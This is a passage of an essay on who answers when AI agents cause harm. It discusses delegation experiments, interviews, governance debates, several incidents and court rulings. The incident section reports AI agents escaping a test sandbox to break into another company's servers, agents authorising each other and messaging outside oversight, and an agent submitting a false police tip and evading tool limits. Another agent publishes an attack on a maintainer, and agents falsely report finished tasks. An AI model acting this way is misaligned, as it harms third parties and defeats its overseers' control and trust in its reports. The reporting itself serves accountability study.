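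People usually instruct current AI agents in ordinary language, and Köbis and colleagues tested this kind of instruction separately. They asked 390 people to write instructions for a human agent and for an AI agent playing the same game. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear sign that people asked the AI to cheat more. A further experiment used a 35% tax on earnings, with the proceeds going to the Red Cross. Participants intended AI agents to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents 85.0%, a real but small difference.

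The human and AI agents differed far more. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax experiment. Those models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on the particular kind of cheating to the end of each user's instructions was the most effective remedy, but also the most laborious.

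This matters for responsibility as well as honesty. A clerk whose manager tells her to refuse valid claims can object, and she shares the blame if she complies. Replacing her with an AI agent that simply complies removes a person who might have stopped the wrong and would have had to answer for it.

### Whether blaming the AI lets people off

The die game shows what people do when a machine acts for them, but not whom they hold accountable afterwards. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied that question in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, an experiment with managers in human resources and finance. Each manager had to review and sign off five job descriptions or five budgets in which the researchers had planted errors. Everyone in the same field received the same documents, and only the stated source varied: an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee.

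Calling the source an AI employee instead of an AI tool had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome across the whole sample. But among the 23% of the 1,261 surveyed managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisational charts, the "employee" label lowered the accountability that managers assigned to themselves by about 9 percentage points and raised the AI's by about 8. The share of errors they caught fell from roughly 44% to 37%, and their requests for someone else to review the documents rose from about 50% to 72%.

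So blaming the AI reduced the blame these managers took themselves by almost the same amount. But if the question made them divide a fixed total, any blame they gave the AI had to come from somebody else, and their answers couldn't show the abundance of responsibility that Kiener describes, in which several parties each answer for the whole harm.

The subgroup is also small, with about 290 managers, or fewer than 100 for each label if the three groups were equal. The researchers randomised the label but not whether a company listed AI agents on its organisational chart. Companies that list them tend to be larger, are more often in technology or financial services, and have managers who are keener on AI, so something other than the chart may explain why the label mattered in those companies. BCG, the consultancy whose research institute took part in the study, has a short notice of an article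 by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*. The notice presents the 9-point and 8-point shifts as findings from more than 1,200 managers and doesn't mention the subgroup.

Another limit is that the managers were judging themselves, so they had a reason to want something else to blame. A customer whose claim was refused has no such reason, and may not care whether the retailer calls its software a tool or a colleague. An experiment on how outsiders divide blame would have to ask people like this customer.

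Wiles and colleagues call the result an "accountability wedge", because some responsibility appears to move to a system that nobody can discipline. One manager they interviewed said, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." But the AI passes none of the three tests, so these managers gave the 8 points to something that couldn't answer for the missed errors.

### Accounts that leave the AI out

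People can also make the opposite mistake and claim a decision that an AI largely made for them. A trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, gives reason to doubt that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Anthropic's article based on the trial, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), says people usually assume that they do.

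Fifty professional analysts each analysed a dataset with an AI coding agent and then recommended whether to extend or end a policy. They faced four choices of method, each between two options that a competent analyst could defend. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flip.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, they would have matched it about half the time. The evidence on the final recommendation is weaker. Reversing which recommendation the agent favored moved the analysts' own recommendations by 17 percentage points, which could be chance. But in an exploratory analysis, the coin flips predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

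Afterwards, more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The trial was in effect a hint test on people, and most of the analysts' explanations left out the influence that had shaped their choices. The rates can't be compared with those for models because the tasks and scoring differed, but the result weakens the idea that having a person sign off on a decision makes the reasons for it easier to trace.

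Suppose the refund agent passes doubtful claims to the refunds manager with a recommendation. The coffee machine may have failed because of a defect or because the customer never descaled it, and the agent recommends refusing the refund. The manager reads its argument, agrees, and later sincerely defends the refusal as her own judgement. She is responsible for it, as she would be if a colleague had persuaded her, because she had the authority to decide and time to think. But if the agent is biased towards blaming customers, her explanation won't reveal the bias, and the retailer will have no reason to correct it. A log of what the agent recommended before she decided would help the retailer more than asking her.

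All 50 analysts worked with an AI, so the trial can't show whether they would have deferred as much to a respected human colleague.

### The nearest human

The phrase "moral crumple zone" comes from two accidents that predate AI agents, which the anthropologist Madeleine Elish examined in a 2019 paper of that name. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel led the operators to believe the valve had closed, but it showed only whether the valve was receiving power, not its position. They cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Thirty years later, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, leaving the flying to pilots who had little practice doing it by hand at that altitude. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on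 board died.

In both cases much of the public account settled on human error. Elish objects that the automation had shaped the errors, by misinforming the operators and by leaving the pilots out of practice for the hardest moment of the flight. She compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

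The operators and pilots did make mistakes, but Elish argues that they took more of the blame than their control over events justified. Two famous accidents can show that this happens and how, but not how often. Interviews with employees who work alongside decision software suggest that some people experience a milder version in their everyday work.

### Explaining decisions that software made

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers for *From Tool to Agent*. Six came from healthcare, five from finance, and five from jobs in which software scheduled the work or guided management decisions. Each had used a decision system at work for at least three months. Many of these systems were simpler than current AI agents, and the researchers' definition includes software that follows fixed rules. They looked at who made each decision and who had to justify it, and found three arrangements.

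In healthcare, the system assisted doctors by suggesting a diagnosis or marking a possible bleed on a scan. The doctor made the decision and was accountable for it. The doctors wanted help with checking the output. One radiologist wanted the system to warn him when an image was unlike those it had been trained on.

In finance, the system was an arbiter that approved or refused loans, and bank staff told the customers. Lee and colleagues call these workers "explainers-of-record" because they answered on the bank's behalf for decisions they hadn't made. One said of refused customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Another had seen two friends apply in very similar circumstances. The system approved one and refused the other, and he could only apologize.

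These workers needed reasons they could pass on, above all what a customer could change to get a different result. They also wanted to correct the system when it missed something. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed a medical emergency or a natural disaster, and said they would have judged these more leniently than the software did. They had few ways to record such circumstances or change the outcome.

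In the third arrangement, the system was in effect a manager. It assigned shifts and workstations at a restaurant chain, for instance, or recommended candidates to a recruiting director. People could depart from its output but had to justify doing so. The recruiting director said that once a recommendation had appeared, choosing something else felt like "the decision that needs defending". A supply chain analyst complained that colleagues who ignored the system disrupted everyone else's work.

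That third arrangement may help explain why a human check so often adds little. If a reviewer has to defend each decision to overrule the AI but never a decision to follow it, following it is safer for her, whatever the facts of the case. The retailer could balance this by also asking its reviewers to give reasons for a sample of the refusals they uphold.

The refund agent is an arbiter, and the employee who handles complaints is its explainer-of-record. She is better placed than the bank staff if she can look up the delivery date and reverse the refusal herself. If the retailer took that power away to save time, she would still receive the complaints but could only repeat the agent's reasons. Lee and colleagues call this mismatch an "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which the worker still has to answer for a decision that the software now makes.

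Sixteen interviews can't show how common the mismatch is. Each role also came almost entirely from one sector, so some apparent effects of the arbiter role may come from working in a bank. The researchers spoke only to workers, who may bear the burden of explaining a decision without being blamed for it. A customer who asks a banker for an explanation may blame the bank, the software or her own credit history.

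*Let me explain* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) is a field study of experts in the same position in banking, biotechnology and recruitment, and its conclusion is less gloomy. These experts could not overrule the AI's decisions but were still responsible for presenting them to clients. Mayer and colleagues found that this could strengthen or erode an expert's authority, depending on whether clients recognised the expert's knowledge and whether the work offered chances to learn. In Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026), they describe employees defending decisions that they "often do not fully understand".

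For the retailer, this suggests that the complaints job could be worth doing well. An employee who hears every week why customers think the agent is wrong may be the first to notice that it counts from the order date, but that helps only if somebody acts on what she learns.

Some people in this position don't want the reasons. *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) reports an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which people acted as loan officers, deciding on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI's predictions of default. They avoided looking into the AI's reasoning when it caused them moral discomfort. The bank staff in the interviews, however, complained that they weren't given the reasons. This may be because they faced customers who wanted an answer, so even a reason they disliked was better than none. If so, a retailer that keeps its decision-makers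 away from complaints also removes one of their motives for asking how the agent decides.

The findings from the experiment and the interviews are compatible because they concern different people and different kinds of responsibility. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers judged privately who was accountable for documents they had approved, and some of the responsibility moved from managers to the AI. In the interviews, bank staff described who had to face customers, and customers went straight to a human being. Both could happen at the same retailer. The manager who approved an AI agent might come to think of its errors as the agent's own, while a junior employee who had no part in choosing it apologises for them all day.

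### Finding out who owns an agent

A company can't name the person who answers for an agent if it doesn't know that the agent exists. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners who govern AI in large organisations and surveyed 370 executives. Some companies let employees without technical training build agents, and now have thousands of agents with no record of who is in charge of each. Nearly all the practitioners wanted to begin with an inventory of which agents exist, where they run and who owns them.

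Even with an inventory, the owner may be hard to identify, because agents often work with the access rights of whoever made them. A healthcare practitioner described how an employee who is allowed to see patient records can build an agent and share it with a colleague who isn't, which lets the colleague reach the records through the agent. The employee is the obvious owner, but she may not have known about the colleague's restrictions, and the colleague may have assumed that the company had approved the tool. Whoever set up the system to give agents their makers' access had more control over the breach than either of them, but probably won't be named in the agent's record.

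The practitioners were particularly worried about agents that deal with other agents, because data can leak several steps away from anyone who would notice. They also feared agents that keep setting themselves new tasks with no clear owner to stop them, especially when those agents can do something irreversible, such as deleting a database. They doubted that a company deploying many agents could supervise every decision, even though regulators tend to hold the deployer responsible. In the survey, 80.2% of executives rated automatic blocks on agents that break company policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails. For human oversight of high-impact decisions, 40% gave the top rating, but that figure excludes those who rated it critical, so it doesn't show that executives care less about oversight.

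Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance services and stands to gain if companies want inventories and audit trails. That is a reason to be careful with the survey's account of demand, but it doesn't make the healthcare example less plausible.

### One name or the whole system

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG asked a panel of experts whether they agreed with the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), 21 of the 29 experts who responded agreed (55%) or strongly agreed (17%). Five disagreed or strongly disagreed, and three were neutral.

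Most of those in the majority worried that people would use AI agents as an excuse to avoid responsibility. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore described the failure they feared: "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement and held that governance does not necessarily fail when it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought it was wrong to treat them that way for high-stakes decisions but possibly fine for others.

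The dispute is narrower than the percentages suggest. A retailer can let an agent decide small refunds without a person approving each one, which treats the agent as an autonomous decision maker, and still be held accountable for every refund. Walsh's answer fits that arrangement, and Chesterman's complaint doesn't count against it as long as nobody at the retailer disclaims responsibility. The vote is also no guide to opinion in general, because the organisers chose the panel for its expertise. BCG reports that in an earlier survey by the same two organisations, which used rather different wording, 69% of executives agreed that "holding agentic AI accountable" requires new management approaches. That phrase presupposes that an AI can be held accountable.

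The organisers drew several recommendations from the panel, two of which are in tension. One is to name a human who is accountable for every decision. The other is to share responsibility by governing the whole system, including the developers who built the agent, the company that deploys it and the people who decided what it would do. SmarterArticles points out that naming a person is much easier than building a working system of shared responsibility. A company might therefore stop after naming someone, and that employee could become a moral crumple zone.

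There is still a good case for naming a responsible person. A customer can't question a developer, a designer, a retailer and a refunds team about one coffee machine, and if nobody is named, each can refer her to another. The managers who asked for extra reviews but caught fewer errors show how people inside a company can also rely on each other's checks. Wiles and colleagues recommend making one person ultimately responsible for each AI agent's work, but their experiment didn't test this, and opinion panels can't. A better test would give some teams a named owner and others none, then compare how many errors they catch and how well they answer complaints.

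The two recommendations conflict only if the named person is supposed to bear all the responsibility. She could instead be the first person who has to answer. In Bovens's terms, she would be the actor when the customer questions her and part of the forum when she questions the designer, the developer and her own directors. If the agent counts from the order date, she apologises, repays the $180 and finds out who wrote the instruction and who approved it. The designer then has to explain the instruction to her, so the customer deals with one person and whoever made the mistake still has to answer for it.

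For this to work, she must be able to suspend the agent, see its logs, reverse its decisions and get answers from the suppliers. The retailer would have to secure the right to those answers when it buys the software. She must also be able to tell the directors, without risking her job, that the agent is handling more claims than her team can supervise. If she has the title but not these powers, she is in the same position as the bank employee who could only apologise. Like the manager who sets the volume of claims, she should answer for how the refund programme runs, not for each decision.

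It also matters who chooses the owner. TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?* reports that the people who want to place the liability on an organisation's technical staff are often its non-technical decision makers. At the retailer, the directors might name the engineer who connected the agent to the order database. She could explain the connection well, but it was the head of customer service who decided to replace the clerks, set the $200 limit and chose how many claims the agent would handle. The head of customer service already had the power over refunds that the clerks once used on the retailer's behalf.

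## Incidents in which AI agents did harm, and who answered

The refund example spells out who did what, so it is easy to say who should answer. Real organisations have had to work this out after the harm. The questions to ask about each of the five incidents below are what authority the AI had, who explained what happened, who bore the loss and who made the correction. Three of the incidents involve AI agents. In the other two, which involve a city's chatbot and a consultancy's report, the AI only wrote text, but it appeared under the name of an organisation that people trusted.

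### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where researchers and companies share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into part of its servers and reached some internal datasets and passwords, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face didn't know whose system it was when it published the disclosure on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own and had escaped from an internal test of how well its models could attack software.

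OpenAI had authorised the agents to attack practice targets inside an isolated environment but not to leave it, and some agents acknowledged this in their reasoning texts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that paused after noting that its instructions didn't cover Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO", and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. A refund clerk would make the same mistake by letting a colleague at the next desk approve a $5,000 claim. Other agents saw what was happening and declined to take part.

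Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face, but its staff's decisions made the intrusion more likely. They ran the test without the safeguards that customers' versions have, because they wanted to measure the models' full ability. When OpenAI later repeated the test with its normal ChatGPT setup, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Staff also did not use the software that monitors agents' reasoning text, although they already used it on much of their other internal work. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

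The test added to the pressure. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in unauthorised messages to one another. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that may have had no solution.

OpenAI also had warnings. In late May a team there saw an agent using these messages and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests, but the leaders who handled the repair didn't know how significant the messages were. OpenAI stopped the agents only after an alert on 19 July, three days after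 Hugging Face had gone public about the breach.

This resembles Romanchuk and Bondar's responsibility vacuum, since the people who could have stopped the test lacked some of the information they needed. But it isn't a responsibility gap, because OpenAI as an organisation had the information and controlled the test. It was the developer, deployer and operator, so it could hardly blame a customer or supplier. Its summary mentions teams and leaders but names no one, so it doesn't show who inside the company answered to whom.

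OpenAI explained itself in some detail, in an account that draws on what the agents did and wrote at the time. To produce it, staff used AI to search more than 7 billion log entries, according to Forlini (2026) in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, investigated the models' behaviour separately and published their own report.

Hugging Face bore most of the loss. Its staff worked around the clock, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced passwords and brought in outside specialists. The company also apologised to its users for the disruption. Some private data from its site ended up in a public dataset, and the agents also used four accounts on other companies' services. OpenAI had costs too, but none of that money went to Hugging Face. Its investigation took computing time worth between $4 million and $15 million by Forlini's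 estimate, though some of that may have come out of its existing research budget. OpenAI also delayed its own research.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had acted without malice, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He still asked OpenAI to publish the full record of what the agents did and to give $100 million of computing power to help Hugging Face's community build better defences, rather than to repay the cost of the intrusion. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by late July.

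A lawsuit filed in September won't compensate Hugging Face either, because it seeks no damages and Hugging Face is not a party (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology is asking a court to bar OpenAI from accessing other people's computers without permission. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

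Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses in its systems. OpenAI locked away the research model that had done most of the damage, paused some training and required monitoring for tests of its more capable models. It also wrote clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the June alert had fallen under that rule, the staff on call would have had to justify letting the test continue.

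### The tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, when OpenAI's agents had not yet been contained, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders, indicating that the sender might have information about one of the cases. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had assigned the model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out.

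The limits of the model's authority are less clear here than in OpenAI's test. Nobody at Anthropic wanted it to contact the police, but anyone who tells an agent to make up tasks and perform them on live websites should expect it to submit a form it finds. Preventing this required either a clear rule against submitting forms or a copy of the website disconnected from the real one.

Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip. For most of that time, Anthropic seems not to have known what its model had done. Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) relays a report that the company took more than two months to find out. If so, it told the police within about three weeks of learning of the tip.

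Until then, the police didn't know that anything had happened, so they had no reason to ask Anthropic for an explanation. In Bovens's terms, there was an actor but only a possible forum. When the police searched their website's records, they found the tip marked as spam and confirmed that it had never reached them. The harm was therefore small, but Anthropic can't take credit for that. If the tip had got through, detectives might have spent days on it and a family might have had its hopes raised for nothing.

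Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published a wider report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes four kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, accessing data that required a fee or an access code, and evading the limits on a tool for reading webpages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal, and says it notified each agency and briefed the White House.

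Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Both are good reasons, but without the names outsiders can't check whether the impact was minimal. The affected agencies can, so Anthropic has answered to them more fully than to the public. The Philadelphia case is the exception because the police issued their own statement, telling technology companies to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

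Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Cutting off access is the more reliable measure because it works even if the model hasn't improved.

### An agent with no known operator

In February 2026 an AI agent running on OpenClaw, which is open-source software, submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project wanted a human behind each contribution. The agent then researched his past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity.

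Nguyen and colleagues tried out their diagnostic questions on this incident and point out that the agent had an invented human identity, while its operator remained unidentifiable. People could name only the agent, which couldn't answer for what it had done. The agent published an apology, but Shambaugh couldn't know whether the same agent would behave differently the next day, or whether its operator would let it.

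Shambaugh later reported that someone claiming to be the operator had contacted him anonymously. This person called the project a social experiment and denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. That explanation may well be true, but it made no one accountable, because nobody could question the person under their own name, check the story properly or impose any consequence. Shambaugh bore the damage to his reputation and spent his time defending himself.

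An unidentified person set the agent up, gave it the means to publish, and could have required it to ask before posting about a named person. Whoever set it up meets the usual conditions for at least some responsibility, so this is not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense.

A website could suspend the agent's account, but the operator could open another within minutes. Leibo and colleagues suggest giving agents permanent registered identities. These would help more here than with the refund agent, whose owner is already known, provided the register linked each agent to a person or company. An operator who wanted to stay hidden could still run open-source software without registering it, so websites would also have to refuse unregistered agents.

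### A city's chatbot and a consultancy's report

New York City put a chatbot on its official MyCity website in October 2023 to answer questions from business owners. It couldn't issue a licence or a fine, but in March 2024 the news site The Markup found it giving advice that would have led businesses to break the law. It said, for instance, that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers.

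Eric Adams, then the mayor, admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online while the city worked on it. The site warned users not to treat its answers as legal advice. This is a version of Nissenbaum's ownership without liability, since the city offered guidance on its own rules and left users to bear the risk of believing it. The Markup's reporters found the errors by asking the questions themselves. Their tests did not identify a business owner who had lost money, so no one had to decide who would pay, as a tribunal did for Air Canada's chatbot. In January 2026, nearly two years after the errors became public, the next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut the chatbot down.

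Deloitte's Australian firm answered faster for errors in a report it wrote for the Australian government. The government had paid it about A$440,000 to review a system that automatically penalises people who miss the conditions for their welfare payments. After the report came out in 2025, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited publications that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that its staff had used a generative AI model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The government department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

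The AI in this case had no authority of its own. Deloitte's consultants chose to use it and put their firm's name on the result, so they remained responsible, and they could have checked each citation in a few minutes. That makes this the clearest of the five cases, but it is also the least like an AI agent at work.

The Deloitte case is also the only one in which somebody got money back. The likely reason is that the government was a client with a contract, and Deloitte presumably wanted to sell it more work. Hugging Face had no such leverage over OpenAI, and Shambaugh didn't even know whom to approach. One case can't establish the cause, but a customer of the retailer is closer to the Australian government's position than to Shambaugh's, because she knows who sold her the coffee machine and the retailer would like her to come back.

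### A staged study of agents and their owners

Records of real incidents are patchy, so a study in which researchers watched everything is useful. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts, a chat server and almost unlimited control of their own virtual computers. Each agent had an owner. Over two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The paper describes eleven of the resulting failures.

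Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, or used computing resources without limit. One agent was supposed to keep something confidential but had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program and did not properly check whether the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a job when the state of the computer showed they had not.

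The false reports matter for the test of explanation because they concern simple facts. A person can check whether a file still exists much more easily than why a model deleted it.

Shapira and colleagues use "responsibility" to mean the accountability of people and institutions, and they don't claim that the agents are moral agents. But they don't say which people or institutions should answer, and they call the questions of accountability and delegated authority unresolved. The email case shows why these questions are hard to resolve. The owner could have given the agent a tool for deleting single messages. The researchers who set up the experiment let it change almost anything on its computer. OpenClaw's developers made such a setup possible, and the company behind the model trained it to be helpful to whoever is writing. Each of them contributed, and each could reasonably say that the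 damage depended on what the others did.

Kiener would hold all of them answerable, though in a real deployment most people would ask the owner first.

The study is a limited guide to ordinary use because the researchers were trying to cause failures and gave the agents far more freedom than a sensible company would. The agents were also less independent than their permissions allowed. They often got stuck and asked for instructions, and people initiated most of their actions.

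### What "went rogue" hides

News reports on the Hugging Face intrusion often called the agents rogue, as in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An employee who goes rogue has acted against instructions, so people tend to blame the employer less. Calling an AI agent rogue likewise shifts blame onto the agent, which, unlike an employee, can't bear it.

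DeBardeleben objects that OpenAI's agents hadn't abandoned their task, since they were still looking for solutions to the test. This is only partly right. According to OpenAI's later account, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting access that might be useful to the others. "Rogue" is a fair description of that behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI took enough care, since agents can go rogue because their developer was careless.

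In its defense, OpenAI could point out that it had tested the isolated environment and that the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about. This makes the escape harder to foresee, but it doesn't explain why nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning. Delangue told Forlini that checking agents' logs constantly "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring".

Some security researchers preferred to call the incident human error. The Next Web argues that the wording matters because the whole industry needs new defences if a machine escaped by itself, whereas OpenAI owes only an apology if an engineer set up the test badly. The claim about the apology seems backwards, since a company that caused harm through its own mistake usually has a stronger duty to compensate the victim than one that was merely unlucky. The two descriptions are also compatible, because the agents did things that no one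 had told them to do and staff made decisions that allowed it.

Milder words can obscure responsibility just as much. Anthropic says most of the behaviour in its October report was "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task. Both companies describe what happened as unintended, which is no doubt true, but people are often responsible for things they didn't intend. In the Philadelphia case, a plainer description would be that Anthropic's staff let an agent act on live websites and didn't notice for two months that it had written to the police.

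### What case reports can't show

The party at fault often writes the main account of an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed facts that embarrassed them, which is a reason to take their reports seriously. But they also chose what to leave out, and outsiders can't easily tell what that was. When OpenAI says its current monitor would have caught the agents, it is admitting that it should have been running one, but it is also promoting the monitor.

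A company that investigates itself honestly can still miss incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the search missed some records. Staff found a fourth case in August while gathering material to share with METR. They then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Without the outside review, the fourth case might have gone unnoticed for longer.

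Of the 481 million records searched, only 9.2 million showed possible signs of internet access, without which an agent can't break into a website. Four incidents in 9.2 million records is about one in 2.3 million, but this isn't a rate of harm, because the search was for serious intrusions and would have missed something like the false tip. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible examples of agents misbehaving. Nobody can say how common the problem is until someone has sorted these and counted how often agents ran without trouble.

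The selection of cases also makes it look more likely than it is that someone will answer for the harm. A large company with a reputation to protect and staff to investigate publishes a long report, but when no one traces a harm to an agent, there may be no report. The Shambaugh case became known because he noticed the post, understood what had written it and could describe it to a large audience. Many people in his position would have taken it for an unpleasant blog post by a stranger.

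Finally, the Hugging Face and Philadelphia incidents happened when developers were testing their own models, so they offer little evidence about cases like the refund agent's, where a developer, a designer, a deployer and an operator can each blame one of the others. The table lists who answered for each of the five incidents.

| Incident | What authority the AI had | Who explained | Who bore the loss | Who made the correction |
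|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | To attack practice targets in an isolated test | Hugging Face, then OpenAI, with a separate report by METR and Redwood Research | Mostly Hugging Face; OpenAI paid for its own investigation and delays | Both companies |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | To invent tasks on live webpages and perform them | Anthropic, 81 days later | The police, though the loss was small | Anthropic |
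| Attack on Scott Shambaugh | To submit code and publish posts | The agent, then an anonymous person claiming to be its operator | Shambaugh | Nobody who could be identified |
| MyCity chatbot | To answer questions on the city's official website | The mayor, after journalists exposed the errors | Anyone who relied on a wrong answer | The city, nearly two years later |
| Deloitte's report | None; consultants used it to help with their work | Deloitte, after an academic found the errors | Deloitte repaid part of its fee | Deloitte |

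## Court decisions, statutes and professional rules

The customer with the broken coffee machine has an advantage over Hugging Face and Scott Shambaugh, because she has a contract with the company whose AI agent made the mistake. She asked for her money back in time, so the retailer owes her $180. A judge could order the retailer to pay without finding out why the agent miscounted, whether anyone was careless, or whether the agent understood what it was doing.

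Other victims have no such promise, or only one made by an AI. Courts can then hold a person or company liable in four main ways: by treating the AI's output as the company's own statement, finding that somebody was careless, applying the law on agents and employees, or treating the AI as a defective product. None of these requires a court to decide whether the AI is a moral agent.

### The company's own words

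In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website said that people who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot linked to another page that ruled this out. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused to refund the difference.

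In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this argument in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The phrase is his summary, though later accounts often quote it as the airline's. He rejected the argument because the chatbot was just part of the website, and Air Canada was responsible for all the information on it.

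The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Rivers still had to find that Air Canada had been careless. He noted that the airline hadn't explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they should have to check one against the other. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in compensation plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

The Air Canada chatbot decision is weaker evidence about AI than its fame suggests. It came from a small-claims tribunal and, as Business Law Today notes, isn't a court decision. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman points out that Air Canada could have tried to show that it had trained and tested the chatbot carefully, but gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot. He also mentions a report that the chatbot didn't use AI. If that report is right, the tribunal only applied an old rule about ordinary software.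 In 1972, a US appeals court had already held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had produced.

A German court has since reached a similar result about text that a generative model certainly wrote. In January 2026 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results, described a publisher as known for dubious business practices and linked it to companies that trap people in subscriptions. Two publishing companies sued. On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims and set fines of up to €250,000 per violation (case 26 O 869/26).

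German courts normally treat a search engine as an intermediary, which has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. According to PPC Land's account of the written judgment, the Munich court had three reasons for treating the overviews as Google's own statements.

1. They were more than a list of links. They answered the search with "Yes", arranged the material under new headings and ended with advice.
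2. They made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The first source they cited didn't mention the publishers at all.
3. If Google weren't liable, the publishers would have no adequate remedy, since the owners of the linked pages had never made the claims.

Google argued that informed users know to check what an AI tells them. The court replied that the overviews carried no warning and would be far less useful if people had to check every link.

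The court described the opinion about the publisher as the result of an algorithm, not of anyone's conviction, and gave it less weight as free expression for that reason. Keshet argues that a model's statements don't commit the model to anything. The court could have agreed with him and still held Google responsible for them, because Google had introduced the system and controlled it.

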